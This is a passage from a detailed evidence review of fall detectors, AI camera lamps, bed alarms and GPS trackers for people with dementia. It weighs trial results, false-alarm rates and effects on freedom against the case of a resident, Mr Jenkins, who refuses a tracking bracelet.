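All four views give danger some weight, so any judgment about Mr Jenkins's bracelet depends partly on how much harm such a device prevents. Most of the evidence concerns falls. People with dementia are two to three times as likely to fall as other older people, according to Khanna, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) in *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*.

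Most of the evidence concerns falls. People with dementia are two to three times as likely to fall as other older people, according to *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* (Khanna, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026).

### Preventing a fall and finding someone who has fallen

A monitor prevents a fall if, for example, it alerts a nurse who reaches a resident before he tries to stand. An alert sent after a fall is too late to prevent injuries from the fall itself, such as a broken hip, but a quick response can still shorten the time the person spends on the floor.

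*Evaluation of Nobi Pilot, Lancashire and South Cumbria* (Capstick, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 29 earlier publications on fall detectors, alongside its evaluation of a ceiling lamp that detects falls. Most of the reviewed studies found no significant drop in falls or injuries, but every study that measured "long lies" reported an improvement. A long lie usually means more than an hour on the floor, and it can cause dehydration, pressure injuries and a dangerous breakdown of muscle. The report cites a British review which found that about 20% of older people who fall stay on the floor that long.

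Better detection can make a useful device look harmful. When seven care homes in Suffolk installed the same lamps in 87 rooms, recorded falls went up. The evaluator attributed this to the lamps having detected falls that staff used to miss. Before-and-after figures are therefore hard to interpret unless researchers count falls the same way in both periods.

### Bed and chair alarms

Hospitals tested simpler alarms long before AI systems. In 2012 Ronald Shorr and colleagues published a trial covering 16 hospital units and 27,672 patients. They encouraged staff on some units to use more bed alarms, and found no significant effect on falls.

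Later research has not made a much stronger case for alarms. *Disinvestment in the presence of uncertainty* (2021), the protocol for an Australian trial, describes a review that pooled two hospital trials and found that patients with alarms were 0.93 times as likely to fall as those without (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 2.24). The interval is so wide that alarms could prevent most falls or double them, so the result does not show that alarms are useless. *Nurses’ experiences of using falls alarms in subacute care* (Considine, Berry and colleagues, 2023) reports that no randomised trial of alarms alone had found a significant effect on falls or fall injuries. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analyses of Mobilization Alarms for Prevention of Falls* (Haines, Stephen and colleagues, 2026) looked for flaws in study design that might explain why some studies found strong benefits and others found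 harm.

One of the later trials tested a sensor that patients wore on the chest. *Functionalities of the Nobi device*, the appendices to the Lancashire evaluation, describes how three wards in two Australian hospitals switched to the sensor one at a time. Nurses chose which risky behaviours, such as leaving the room, should trigger an alert. The researchers compared 1,152 patients treated after the switch with 1,962 treated before it and found no significant difference in falls or injurious falls. The odds of falling were 1.54 times as high with the sensor, but the confidence interval (0.91 to 2.61) includes 1, which would mean no effect.

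That trial also lost 153 patients during the sensor periods, compared with 33 during usual care. Most of them dropped out because they were agitated and pulled the device apart. Only about one in six patients in the trial had dementia, so a home where nearly everyone has it might lose a larger share.

Alarms may fail to prevent falls because they sound when the person is already moving. A nurse washing someone three doors away has only seconds to get there. Alarms may work better in care homes, where staff can learn when each resident tends to get up, but there is little evidence from such homes. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults* (2025) reviewed studies from hospitals and long-term care. Of nine studies that counted falls, only one found a significant benefit, an average of 1.6 fewer falls a month. None of the four that counted injurious falls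 found a significant reduction.

### What reduces falls in care homes

Care homes have better-tested ways to prevent falls than monitoring. The Cochrane review *Interventions for preventing falls in older people in care facilities* (2025) covers 104 randomised trials with 68,964 participants, but monitoring is not among its main comparisons.

The most effective approach was to assess each resident's risks and act on several at once, by reviewing medication, changing the surroundings, providing walking aids and offering exercise. When care-home staff were closely involved and adapted the plan to each resident's circumstances, including dementia, this approach reduced falls by about 39% across seven trials with 3,553 participants. Programmes without these two features reduced falls much less. The reviewers have moderate confidence in the finding, although it comes from comparing subgroups of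 trials.

Exercise alone reduced the rate of falls by about 32%, but the benefit disappeared when residents stopped exercising. For residents with cognitive impairment, exercise may lower the chance of having any falls by 28%, though the evidence for this is weaker. Vitamin D reduced the rate of falls in trials whose participants had low vitamin D levels.

Fewer falls did not always mean fewer fractures. Exercise may make little or no difference to fractures, although the three trials that measured this were small. In one trial with 7,195 participants, care homes served more dairy food to increase protein and calcium, and fractures from falls dropped by about a third.

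A home that wants to override a resident's refusal of a sensor should therefore show that it has tried these measures. They are less intrusive than a bedroom camera, and there is better evidence that they prevent falls.

Cameras might still help staff tailor prevention to the resident. The manager of Kendal Care Home, one of the homes with lamps, described a man who kept taking his suitcase out of the wardrobe, putting it behind him and tripping over it. Staff saw this on the recording and asked his family to take the suitcase away. That request was more useful than any alarm would have been, but staff might never have known why he was falling without the recording.

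### Cameras and AI in dementia care

Khanna and colleagues found only 13 studies of technology for managing falls in dementia, published between 2015 and 2025. Six of them tested devices only on healthy adults, who acted out falls or moved as people with dementia might. Several of these six reported 95% to 100% accuracy. These figures are weak evidence of how accurate the devices would be in a care home, because a healthy adult who drops onto a mat on purpose does not move like an 85-year-old who loses her balance on the way to the toilet.

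The results were more modest in real patients. On a Canadian dementia unit, software analysed how 54 patients walked to predict who would fall in the next four weeks. It identified 73% of those who fell and correctly predicted that 73% of the others would not. The software might help staff decide whom to assess first, but it would miss more than a quarter of those who fall.

Another of the 13 studies reported a much larger benefit. On a British dementia ward, falls at night dropped by 48% and emergency department visits by 68% after the hospital introduced Oxehealth, a system of cameras and infrared sensors. The study was retrospective, and Khanna and colleagues list the number of patients as not reported. They found no randomised trial large enough to show whether any of these technologies reduces falls or injuries.

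Video can also help staff learn from falls. Capstick and colleagues describe a 2017 pilot by Bayen and colleagues in an American memory care facility with 36 residents, all with dementia. Staff reviewed recordings of falls, moved furniture that people had tripped over, and checked high-risk residents every hour at night instead of every two hours. Falls dropped from 12 at the start to 2 in the last month. With so few falls and no comparison group, chance could explain much of the drop. The extra checks may also have contributed more to it than the cameras. A 2019 study by Xiong and colleagues linked real-time video detection in a dementia care facility to less emergency care, but emergency care can decrease even if people fall as often as before.

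*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter comparison, though not in dementia care. The study compared admissions to a Korean cancer ward before and after it installed ceiling cameras in its shared rooms, matching 3,002 admissions from each period by age, sex, number of diagnoses and length of stay. There were 20 falls before the cameras were installed (1.29 per 1,000 patient-days) and 17 after (1.02 per 1,000).

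The difference was not statistically significant. The later patients had higher scores for fall risk, and after the researchers adjusted for this and for body mass index, the direction of the estimate reversed, with the odds of a fall 1.48 times as high with cameras (confidence interval 0.65 to 3.60). The study had far too few falls to show whether the system was useful. The software also sent an alert when a patient was squatting, bending at the waist or already on the floor, which left nurses little or no time to prevent a fall.

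People who watch the screens themselves can sometimes act earlier. Lee and colleagues describe hospital systems in which one person watches 12 to 15 patients by video and can talk to them through a speaker. A 2022 study of such a system reported 14% fewer falls. A voice from a speaker may stop a cancer patient from getting up alone, but it could frighten someone with dementia.

### The Lancashire lamps

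The evaluation by Capstick and colleagues is much larger than the other studies of AI systems in care homes. The regional health board obtained funding for 800 Nobi lamps, which contain a camera and software that alerts staff when someone falls. The lamps can also light the room softly when a resident gets up at night, warn staff that someone is leaving bed, and replay images of a fall. The board's own team collected the data and wrote the report with researchers from Lancaster University. The manufacturer supplied the records of falls.

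After installation, each lamp spent several weeks in "learning mode", recording falls without alerting anyone. The researchers compared this period with the months after the alerts went live. Across 840 residents, learning mode lasted an average of 28 days and the live period 173 days. Residents fell 31% less often in the live period, after adjusting for the calendar date and for lasting differences between residents, and 32% less often among the 628 whom the lamps recorded in both periods.

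In the summary, falls dropped from 1.85 to 1.28 per resident per month, but in the detailed results the live rate is about 1.03 to 1.06. The lower figures are averages of what the lamps recorded. The 1.28 figure is an adjusted estimate, obtained by reducing 1.85 by 31%, rather than an observed rate.

Even the starting rate, about 22 falls per resident a year, is surprisingly high. Kendal's incident reports show about a third of that rate for the residents who were about to get lamps. The lamps probably recorded falls that staff never learned about, but they also counted some events that were not falls. Kendal's manager said that a lamp reported a fall each time a man with Parkinson's disease got down on his knees to look for things under his bed.

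#### Other reasons why falls might drop

The falls analysis has no control group, so anything else that changed after learning mode could have contributed to the drop. The estimated reduction was 50% without adjustment, 39% after adjusting for calendar date, and 31% after also adjusting for differences between residents. A randomised comparison might find an even smaller reduction.

Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to fall on their own, is one likely contributor. The health board chose homes with many emergency calls for falls over six months, and the managers then chose the residents they thought most likely to fall. If a woman gets a lamp after a month of frequent falls, perhaps caused by an infection or a new drug, she may fall less once the cause has passed. Comparing her later falls with her earlier ones does not remove this problem. Learning mode began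 after the selection, so her falls may already have started to decline, but a few weeks may not have been long enough for them to settle.

Capstick and colleagues argue that residents grow frailer, which would increase falls over time and hide some of the lamp's benefit. But in their own data, residents aged 95 or over fell much less often than younger ones, possibly because they moved around less. Someone who can no longer get out of bed unaided during the live period will also fall less, which would make the lamp look more effective than it is.

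The way falls were counted may also have changed. Staff practised with simulated falls under working lamps during learning mode, and Capstick and colleagues do not say whether they excluded these. Once the alerts were live, staff could pause detection while cleaners were in the room and, for 15 minutes by default, after a fall. Pausing would lower the count without preventing any falls. Repeat alerts are unlikely to explain the whole result, because the odds of a resident having at least one fall on a given day also dropped by 33%.

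A 31% reduction is still much more believable than the 84% the manufacturer reported from an earlier pilot in eight bedrooms. Some of the 31% may be real, since a light at night and a cleared floor could prevent falls, but the study does not show how much.

#### Ambulance calls

The analysis of ambulance calls does have a comparison group, 371 homes without lamps. It includes the 57 homes with recorded calls out of the 68 that installed lamps. Relative to the comparison homes, homes with lamps had 0.84 fewer ambulance trips to hospital per home each month, a statistically significant 24% reduction. Total calls fell by 1.48 per home each month, or 23%, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

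Regression to the mean could affect this result as well, since the board had not chosen the comparison homes for having many calls. The size of the effect is also puzzling, because only 22% of the rooms had lamps and the figures cover calls for any reason, including strokes and chest infections. If the lamps had reduced calls only by preventing 31% of falls in those rooms, falls there would have to account for more than 70% of all ambulance calls from the homes.

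A better explanation may be that staff called fewer ambulances after falls. One home used to call an ambulance whenever a resident on blood thinners fell and nobody saw it, in case of a head injury. With the recording, staff could check whether the resident had probably hit their head. Avoiding a needless night in an emergency department benefits someone with dementia, but it does not make falls less likely.

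#### Kendal Care Home

Kendal allows a comparison within one home, between 21 residents with lamps and 80 without. The report gives the rates as falls per resident per day, but they match the home's 117 recorded falls over three months only if they are monthly. If so, the rate barely changed in rooms with lamps, from 0.63 to about 0.66 falls per resident per month, and rose from 0.30 to 0.55 in the other rooms.

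The researchers count the smaller increase as a sign that the lamps helped. But 81% of the residents who got lamps had fallen in the previous three months, compared with 46% of the others, so they were more likely to improve anyway. However, the comparison may understate the benefit, because the lamps would have alerted staff to more falls. A comparison of 21 residents is too small to show whether the lamps reduced falls.

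#### Time on the floor

The clearest improvement was in how quickly help arrived. Among residents recorded in both periods, the average wait after a fall dropped from 11 minutes to 3. Better health among residents would not explain the shorter wait, but monitoring clearly could, since staff can come sooner if they know that someone has fallen.

A few very long waits raised both averages. The longest was 338 minutes before the alerts went live and 362 minutes afterwards, so at least one fall still went without a recorded response for about six hours. Capstick and colleagues infer from the averages that long lies became rarer, but they do not report how many there were. They also did not measure pressure injuries or other complications. Scores on a health-related quality of life questionnaire did not change significantly.

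Faster help is the best reason for someone who cannot get up or call for help to accept a fall detector, but it is a weaker reason to accept other kinds of monitoring. A sensor that reports only that someone is on the floor can bring help without storing a record of where he has been all week. At Sunny Meadows, the bracelet could show staff where to look for Mr Jenkins, but the home did not introduce it to detect falls.

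### How many alarms are real

A detector can catch nearly every fall even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose a care home has 100 residents who each fall an average of 1.7 times a year. That is 170 falls a year, or about 0.47 a day. A detector that catches 95% of them would produce about 0.44 true alarms a day.

Now suppose that each resident also sets off one false alarm every ten days. The home then has ten false alarms a day and only 0.44 real ones, so about 4% of alarms, or one in 24, are real. This share depends heavily on who has the detector and how often it is wrong.

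| 100 residents | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 falls each a year, one false alarm each every 10 days | 0.44 | 10 | 4% |
| 1.7 falls each a year, one false alarm each every 100 days | 0.44 | 1 | 31% |
| 1.85 falls each a month, one false alarm each every 10 days | 5.8 | 10 | 37% |

The last row uses the rate that the Lancashire lamps recorded in learning mode. It shows why a home gets more from the same device by installing it only for people who fall often. Detectors in every room mostly add false alarms, and they monitor many people who have little to gain from them.

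An alarm system may still be worth having even if only 4% of its alarms are real. Ten false alarms a day, at three minutes each, would take half an hour of staff time across the whole home. The greater danger is alarm fatigue, where staff respond more slowly or stop responding because they expect alarms to be false. A false alarm at night may also mean that a stranger opens a resident's door and switches on the light.

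Alerts for getting out of bed are harder to manage. In a home with 100 residents who each get up twice a night, staff receive 200 correct alerts a night, although on most days there is at most one fall. Staff have to ignore most of the alerts or keep sending people back to bed. Sending people back to bed could reduce falls by reducing walking, which is one reason regulators may treat these alarms as restraints.

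In 2023 the Lancashire health board gave care homes cheaper radar sensors, but staff complained of false alarms and alarm fatigue. The board then turned to the lamps. These worked better for most staff, but some reported alarms set off by cleaners, or by residents who moved an arm or leg over the side of the bed. Others said the lamps sometimes missed falls, which the researchers thought might be due to unreliable Wi-Fi. A missed fall is especially dangerous if staff have come to assume that everyone is safe when no alarm sounds.

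### Telecare for people living at home

At home there may be no nurse nearby, so a fall detector could make a bigger difference to how long someone lies on the floor. Telecare usually combines sensors and alarms in the home with a relative or call centre that responds. Many families mainly want to know whether it allows the person to stay at home longer.

The best test in dementia is the English ATTILA trial (Gathercole et al., 2021), which randomly assigned 495 people to a full or a limited package of assistive technology and telecare. People with the full package did not live at home significantly longer before moving into care. Over two years, they also rated their health-related quality of life slightly lower than the limited group did, though their carers did not rate it lower.

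The trial tested telecare as English councils provided it, and the equipment often did not match what the assessments had recommended, so a better-matched package might do more. The control group also had some basic devices, so the trial does not show that a smoke detector or an emergency button is useless. The result still undermines the claim that a person with dementia must accept more sensors or move into a care home. A family who makes that claim needs evidence from their own situation, such as that the person keeps leaving the house at night and a relative can respond to a sensor alert.

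Studies of older people in general have had mixed results. Capstick and colleagues describe a German study of people aged 75 or over that combined motion sensors and a fall-detecting necklace with visits from a social service. The participants did not have significantly fewer emergency visits or hospital stays than similar people who did not receive the package, possibly because many participants hardly used it. In a Canadian study, people with a personal alarm and, in some cases, home sensors spent more days at home than matched controls. The study was not randomised, so the participants may have differed from the controls in ways that the matching missed.

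### A trial that would settle the question

A convincing trial would assign care homes to monitoring at random. Every home should also offer the tailored prevention that the Cochrane review supports, so that the trial measures what the sensors add. Capstick and colleagues suggest giving all homes the lamps eventually, but in random order. No home would be permanently denied them, and the trial could still separate their effect from seasonal changes and regression to the mean.

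Counting falls fairly is harder. The researchers could install lamps in every home and leave the alerts off in half of them, so that falls were counted the same way in both groups. But a lamp might record a woman lying on the floor for hours without alerting anyone, as could happen in learning mode, and an ethics committee might reasonably refuse to allow that for a year. Comparing fractures and hospital admissions from medical records would be safer, and these depend less on whether a device detected the fall.

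A trial of whether monitoring prevents fractures would have to be large. Capstick and colleagues cite an estimate that 5% of falls cause a fracture. At 1.7 falls per resident a year, 100 residents would have 8.5 fractures a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% reduction, a trial would need roughly 2,600 residents in each group for a year if their risks were independent. It would need more in practice because residents of the same home share staff and routines. It could be smaller if it enrolled only people who fall often.

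Researchers can test alarms that are already in use by removing them. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (2025) describes a trial on 18 hospital wards in Melbourne, covering 157,037 occupied bed days. The trial compared usual alarm use with reduced use and no use, and tested whether falls stayed within an acceptable margin. Care homes could do the same with bed sensors or cameras. If a home has never tested whether its residents are worse off without a device, it has a weak basis for forcing that device on someone who refuses it.

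The trial should also measure what residents lose through monitoring. A home can reduce falls by keeping people in their chairs, so researchers should track how much residents walk, how often staff interrupt them and how many try to remove or avoid the device. The analysis should include residents who refuse the device. Otherwise the result would apply only to people who tolerate monitoring, and researchers would learn little about someone like Mr Jenkins.

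## Does monitoring widen or narrow a person's freedom?

Supporters of trackers argue that if carers can locate a person with dementia, the person will be able to go further and carers will check on them less. If they are right, some conflicts between safety and a person's wishes disappear. A man who hates having someone follow him might accept a GPS watch if it let him walk to a café alone.

### Going out with GPS

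Families who use GPS mostly like it. *Feasibility and effects of using location‐tracking devices to individuals living with dementia* (Kim, Hwang and Hwang, 2025) reviewed ten studies and concluded that the devices gave people more independence outdoors and eased their carers' worry. *Persons with Dementia and Their Caregivers Using GPS* (Øderud, Landmark and colleagues, 2015) followed an unusually large group of 208 people with dementia or similar difficulties in 19 Norwegian municipalities. Some relatives said that without GPS they would have stopped the person from walking alone. One carer described a man who went to the café by himself, met people there and came home.

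The Norwegian study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many participants would have gone out without GPS. Health staff also gave GPS only to people who accepted it and who they thought could walk alone and cope with traffic, so the results have little bearing on someone who pulls the tracker off.

One participant's experience shows how much a person's freedom under monitoring depends on the carers. He used GPS at home, but when he stayed in a nursing home, the staff had no training in it and would not let him take his daily walks alone. "I have been to prison," he said afterwards. "I was not allowed to walk outside."

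*State-of-the-Art Sensors for Remote Care of People with Dementia during a Pandemic*, a 2021 review, found no randomised trial of location technology for people with dementia. The nearest is a Dutch trial of older people in general, described in *Mobile Safety Alarms Based on GPS Technology* (2021), a review of 16 studies. The researchers recruited 203 people who already had an alarm at home and gave 100 of them a mobile one that could also locate them outdoors. After six months, those with the mobile alarm did not go out more often, feel safer or fear falling less than the others. But only 58 of the 100 completed the trial, and participants sometimes left the alarm at home or switched off. The trial therefore tested the effect of being given an alarm more than the effect of carrying one.

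The studies of outings in dementia are weaker still. In one Swedish study, spouses reported that three people with dementia went out independently on a larger share of days when they had a positioning alarm. Another Swedish study recruited 76 people with dementia, but only 20 were in the final sample, and their activity decreased as the illness progressed. GPS may have slowed that decline, but the study had no comparable group without GPS. Economic evaluations in the same review, one of which covered only eight people, suggest that GPS can delay a move into special housing by up to three months, which would be a real gain in freedom.

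There is better reason to think that GPS shortens searches. Milne, van der Pol and colleagues (2014), in *The use of global positional satellite location in dementia*, studied 12 people in Scotland and their carers. The carers recalled that a typical search took 4 hours 44 minutes on average before GPS, and estimated 40 minutes with it. Excluding one 19-hour search, the first figure drops to 2 hours 56 minutes. These figures come from memory because the carers were too busy to keep diaries. A large reduction is still plausible, because GPS shows carers where to start looking.

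Searches became shorter but not always less frequent. The man who had once been missing for 19 hours could later be found in about 45 minutes, but by the end of the study his partner was looking for him two or three times a day. His dementia had worsened, and he still liked to walk.

Seven of the 12 families wanted GPS to support walking alone, but only four managed to use it that way during the study. In some cases the person had already become too nervous to go out. Two carers kept the doors locked and used GPS as a back-up. *Telecaregiving for Dementia*, a review of technology for carers, describes another study in which most carers preferred to use GPS as a back-up to measures such as locked doors or supervision. A tracker used this way can help if the person slips out, but it doesn't give them any more freedom to go out.

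The boundary that triggers an alert shows more directly how much freedom a family intends to allow. One Scottish family drew it around their own road and later extended it to all of Edinburgh. Another reduced the distance from 8 km to 5 km. Others set no boundary, because ordinary outings would have set off the alert or because they found the idea too restrictive.

### Locked doors, restraints and night checks

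In a care home, monitoring may widen freedom by letting residents go into the garden on their own. Van Liempd, Bolt and colleagues (2024), in *Association between freedom of movement and health of nursing home residents*, followed 46 Dutch residents with dementia whose home moved to a new building in September 2020. The old building had locked units, and residents could use its garden only under supervision. In the new building, they could walk through all of the units and the enclosed gardens, while technology such as wristbands that detect wandering kept them from leaving unaccompanied.

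The residents became less agitated. On a scale from 29 to 203, their average score dropped from 54.3 a month before the move to 46.9 nine months after it. Staff also rated them as feeling more at home and getting on better with their carers. But their balance and mobility got worse over the first four months, even though they had more room to walk. The researchers did not measure how much the residents used it.

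This is encouraging evidence for opening doors, but it is little evidence about wristbands. The residents also gained a more comfortable building and easier access to nature, and the study had no comparison group. Care staff, who knew about the move, filled in most of the questionnaires. Twenty residents dropped out, most often because they died of COVID-19. If a good garden fence lets a home open its inner doors, its residents may not need wristbands.

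Researchers know less about whether tags replace restraints such as belts and bed rails. *Algorithmic harms and digital ageism in the use of surveillance technologies* notes that some homes use tracking alongside restraints. One Dutch study measured quality of life in 170 residents with surveillance technology and 22 in physical restraints, but staff probably restrain frailer people, so a difference between the groups would not show that the technology had helped. A better study would count the hours each resident spends in restraints before and after getting a tag, and do the same over that period for similar residents without one.

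Some evidence supports the claim that monitored people face fewer checks at night. Swedish staff said that cameras let them stop waking residents, and *Assistive Technologies in Dementia Care*, a review of earlier research, reports that combining cameras with bed sensors can reduce intrusive checks. But according to *Values of Stakeholders Involved in Applying Surveillance Technology for People With Dementia*, nursing staff tended to continue their usual rounds after new technology was introduced, which leaves residents with both electronic monitoring and in-person checks.

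Technology can also fail to replace locked doors because people don't trust it. *The Moral and Gender Implications of Measures Used to Modulate the Mobility* describes staff who switched off door alarms after too many false alerts, and residents who took off their tags, swapped them or followed someone else out. A manager who sees this may go back to locking the doors.

The main doors at Sunny Meadows stayed locked, so the bracelet could have given Mr Jenkins more freedom only by sparing him some interruptions, and only if staff had stopped going to look for him.

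### Alarms that keep people still

A nursing-home resident with a pressure pad on her chair may learn that leaning forward sets off a loud noise and brings a nurse. If the noise bothers or embarrasses her, she may stop leaning forward and stay in the chair, even though she isn't tied down.

In guidance that took effect in November 2017, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that regulates most American nursing homes, told inspectors how to judge whether a position-change alarm is a restraint. These alarms alert staff when a resident moves, and include pads in beds and chairs, alarmed floor mats, clips attached to clothing and infrared beams. The test is how the alarm affects the particular resident. If she can hear it and is afraid to move in case it goes off, it may have the effect of a physical restraint. Possible harms include reduced mobility, incontinence,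 and poor sleep because she is afraid to turn over.

The definition excludes alarms on doors and lifts that warn staff about unsafe wandering. It would also exclude a location tag that shows staff where someone is but does not alert them when the person moves. Such devices can still limit someone's freedom, but a home would have to look for the effect elsewhere, for example in how often staff bring the person back.

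Sending the alert silently to a nurse's phone removes the noise, but a resident may still learn not to get up if the nurse arrives within seconds and tells her to sit down. If the nurse offers to walk with her instead, the same alert helps her move. A home could check whether the alarm discourages her by recording how often she gets up during a week with it on, then during a week with it off and a member of staff nearby.

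Some devices also restrict what people can express. *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance* includes interviews about a camera that looks for early signs of anger or other negative emotions and alerts a carer. One relative, Ms Schneider, thought it would be terrible if someone came to calm a person down at the first sign of emotion, and compared it to drugging them. "Aggression is just part of life, too," she said. A person who lives with others cannot be free to hit them, but a camera that called a carer at every sign of anger would leave that person very little freedom to be in a bad mood.

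Records can lead to tighter control too. Milne and colleagues counted 48 times in one month that one man crossed his GPS boundary. A family could reasonably take this as a reason to lock the door, particularly since the police once had to help find him. But the crossings also show how much he still wanted to walk. If someone takes the same route every afternoon and always gets home, the record could be a reason to leave the door open. The family has to decide what the record is for before they look at it, or they will tend to notice only the alarming days.

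### What people say about being monitored

The German interviews are one of the few sources in which people with dementia speak for themselves. The researchers interviewed 12 people with dementia and 15 family carers about a GPS bracelet, the emotion-detecting camera and a device that helps with dressing. They explained each device with a short story and a comic strip. All but two of the people with dementia were at an early stage, and most were imagining devices they had never used.

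Mr Baumann, who has dementia, said he would use the bracelet in an emergency and that "it would certainly improve my safety". Mr König, who also has dementia, could imagine it for people with advanced Alzheimer's. Many interviewees did not want the devices yet, but thought they might if their illness progressed. Some did not want the extra independence at all because they were afraid of accidents or of getting lost, and a tracker cannot give them much freedom unless it also makes them more confident.

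The camera was less popular. Mr Schwarz, who had predicted that a tracked man would be reproached for going to the lake, said that when a camera follows you, you think, "I'd rather go somewhere else". Being filmed could change where he chose to sit in his own home, so his objection was not only about who might see the picture.

People can also change their minds after using a device. A woman in the Scottish study at first thought GPS was "absolutely terrible", because she did not want to know that she was "gettin' old and stupid". By the follow-up interview she found it reassuring. Her experience is a reason to offer a trial period, though not everyone will change their mind. One man in that study refused to use his GPS because he considered it an unnecessary intrusion.

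Relatives and staff often agree that safety should come before freedom, but they worry about different things. In the 2025 review of nursing-home research, relatives were willing to accept a wide range of devices, even video, if convinced they would improve the resident's safety and well-being. Staff had to work with the devices, so they also worried about false alarms and about managers using the technology to watch them. Both groups feared that the technology would replace human contact.

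Residents shared that fear. Some regarded surveillance as a condition of moving into a home, and some liked coded doors because these kept other residents out of their rooms. A lock can therefore protect one resident's privacy while limiting another's movement. But much of this evidence about residents comes from other people, so residents and carers may agree less than they appear to.

One study gives a reason for caution about such reports. In *Why Older Adults and Their Children Disagree About In-Home Surveillance Technology* (2020), Clara Berridge, who led the Let's Talk Tech pilot, and Terrie Wetle compared what older Americans and their adult children thought of location tracking, in-home sensors and web cameras. The children liked all three more than their parents did. They also underestimated how well their parents could understand the devices, and how important it was to involve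 them in the decision. The study was about ageing in general rather than dementia, where a parent may well understand less. Even so, a daughter who is sure her father would not understand a tracker should try explaining it to him before she decides without him.

### Two tools for deciding case by case

The same tracker can free one person and confine another, so a general policy on trackers will often be wrong for someone. Researchers have recently published two tools to help people discuss individual cases.

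Howes and colleagues provide a list of questions about locator devices. It begins with what a family or care home wants the device to achieve and for whom, because a tracker may reassure carers without giving the wearer any more freedom. It then covers how people will make and review the decision, and what effects the device may have. When someone who lacks capacity refuses the device, carers should ask what the person is refusing, how often, why this device is necessary for this person, and what they could offer instead.

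At Sunny Meadows, these questions would have shown early on that the home's case was weak. Staff wanted to find Mr Jenkins when his medication was due, and they could have done so in other ways, such as agreeing on a place to meet. But the questions do not settle how much weight safety or autonomy should have, so two homes could answer them all honestly and still make opposite decisions. Howes and colleagues admit that their guidance is "thin" in this sense. They consulted 17 people, including developers, ethicists, care professionals and relatives, but nobody with dementia.

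The other tool is a set of ten cards that van Gaans-Riteco, Stoop and colleagues developed for Dutch nursing homes (*An instrument to facilitate value-driven conversations on surveillance technology*, 2025). Each card describes in simple language one value, such as security or self-direction, from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. The interviewer presents a case involving surveillance technology, and the participant picks the three or four cards that matter most and explains why. A relative and a nurse may both pick security, then discover that the relative means constant monitoring and the nurse means protecting the resident's dignity.

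The researchers tried the cards in 34 interviews and revised the wording as they went. One nurse objected to a sentence about using technology to prevent falls, saying that technology cannot do that, so the team changed the card to focus on noticing risks. The cards were too demanding for residents with moderate to severe dementia, so the researchers asked four residents simpler questions instead. In a meeting about Mr Jenkins, his daughter and the staff might therefore use the cards to explain their values while he could not. Someone would need to tell the meeting what he had shown them by pulling off the bracelet.

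No study has shown that either tool changes decisions. Howes and colleagues say the next step is to test their questions in practice, and van Gaans-Riteco and colleagues tested whether people could understand the cards and use them to talk about their values. Researchers could randomly assign care homes to use one of the tools or hold their usual meetings, then count how often the homes removed or changed a device after a resident objected and how often they lifted another restriction. If both groups made the same decisions, the tool would have improved the conversation without helping the resident.

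Testing the devices themselves is harder. Milne and colleagues warn that social-care staff who believe in GPS may not want to assign anyone to go without it, and that families can buy it anyway. A trial in care homes would be more practical. Homes about to open their inner doors could be randomly assigned either to add wristbands or to rely on fences and staff, provided both arrangements are safe. Researchers would record how far residents walk, how many hours they spend behind locked doors or in restraints, how often staff turn them back, and how often someone enters their rooms at night. That would show whether the wristbands add any freedom beyond what the open doors provide.

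## Can anyone know what the person would have wanted?

Anyone who wants to follow Mr Jenkins's earlier wishes will often find no written record of them. According to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a 2025 review, most people never write an advance directive, and existing directives often don't cover the situation that arises. Without a usable directive, his daughter would have to work out what he would have chosen, a method known as substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this method into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should decide the same way. Researchers have tested how well people and machines answer the factual question, but almost always for decisions about medical treatment.

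### How long preferences last

An old wish is a poor guide if people keep changing their minds. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies in which a total of 5,711 patients reported their goals or preferred care at least twice. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their answer. An earlier review by Auriemma and colleagues found more stability, with most patients' preferences staying the same and about 30% changing, according to a summary in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*.

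Part of the difference may come from how researchers count changes. Murali and colleagues treated a single change at any time as instability. Among the better studies, each extra round of questions was associated with a rise of about seven percentage points in the share of patients who changed. Suppose a woman's view never changes, but one time in ten she gives a different answer from her first because she is tired or misreads the question. She has a 10% chance of looking unstable if researchers ask her once more, and a 47% chance if they ask her six more times.

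Some of the changes are real, though. Individual studies in the review linked them to depression, hopelessness, a recent hospital stay or a poor understanding of the prognosis. Mr Jenkins's daughter should therefore consider when he made each remark. One he made the week after a bad fall is weaker evidence than one he repeated for years.

Broad values might last longer than particular choices. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks, starting with 82 and ending with 64. The importance they gave to remaining independent stayed stable in 86%, compared with only 61% for extending life. However, Murali and colleagues found that overall goals changed about as often as preferences for specific care. Even a stable value may not settle whether someone would want monitoring, because a man who values his independence could refuse a tracker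 as an insult or accept it as a way to keep going out.

These findings may not apply to people with dementia. About half of the studies in Murali's review mainly involved cancer patients. Another review, *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, found that most research covered white people living at home in North America or Europe.

### Whether people adapt to what they dreaded

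People often expect dependence to be unbearable. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which most seriously ill patients rated incontinence or needing care from others as bad as death or worse. In *Relating to the end of life through advance care planning*, a person with dementia said that being "completely demented" would clearly be "the end of the story". The researchers warn that such images may not match how people with advanced dementia see their own situation. This is the factual part of Dresser's argument from poor information.

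The best evidence comes from ratings of quality of life. *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives* (Engel, Sokolova and colleagues, 2024) combined 96 studies in which people with dementia and their carers filled in the same questionnaire about the person's life. Carers generally gave lower ratings. The gap averaged 0.53 standard deviations, a moderate difference, when carers answered from their own point of view, and 0.25 when researchers asked them to answer as the person would. Only two of the studies tried both instructions, so other differences between studies may explain some of the improvement.

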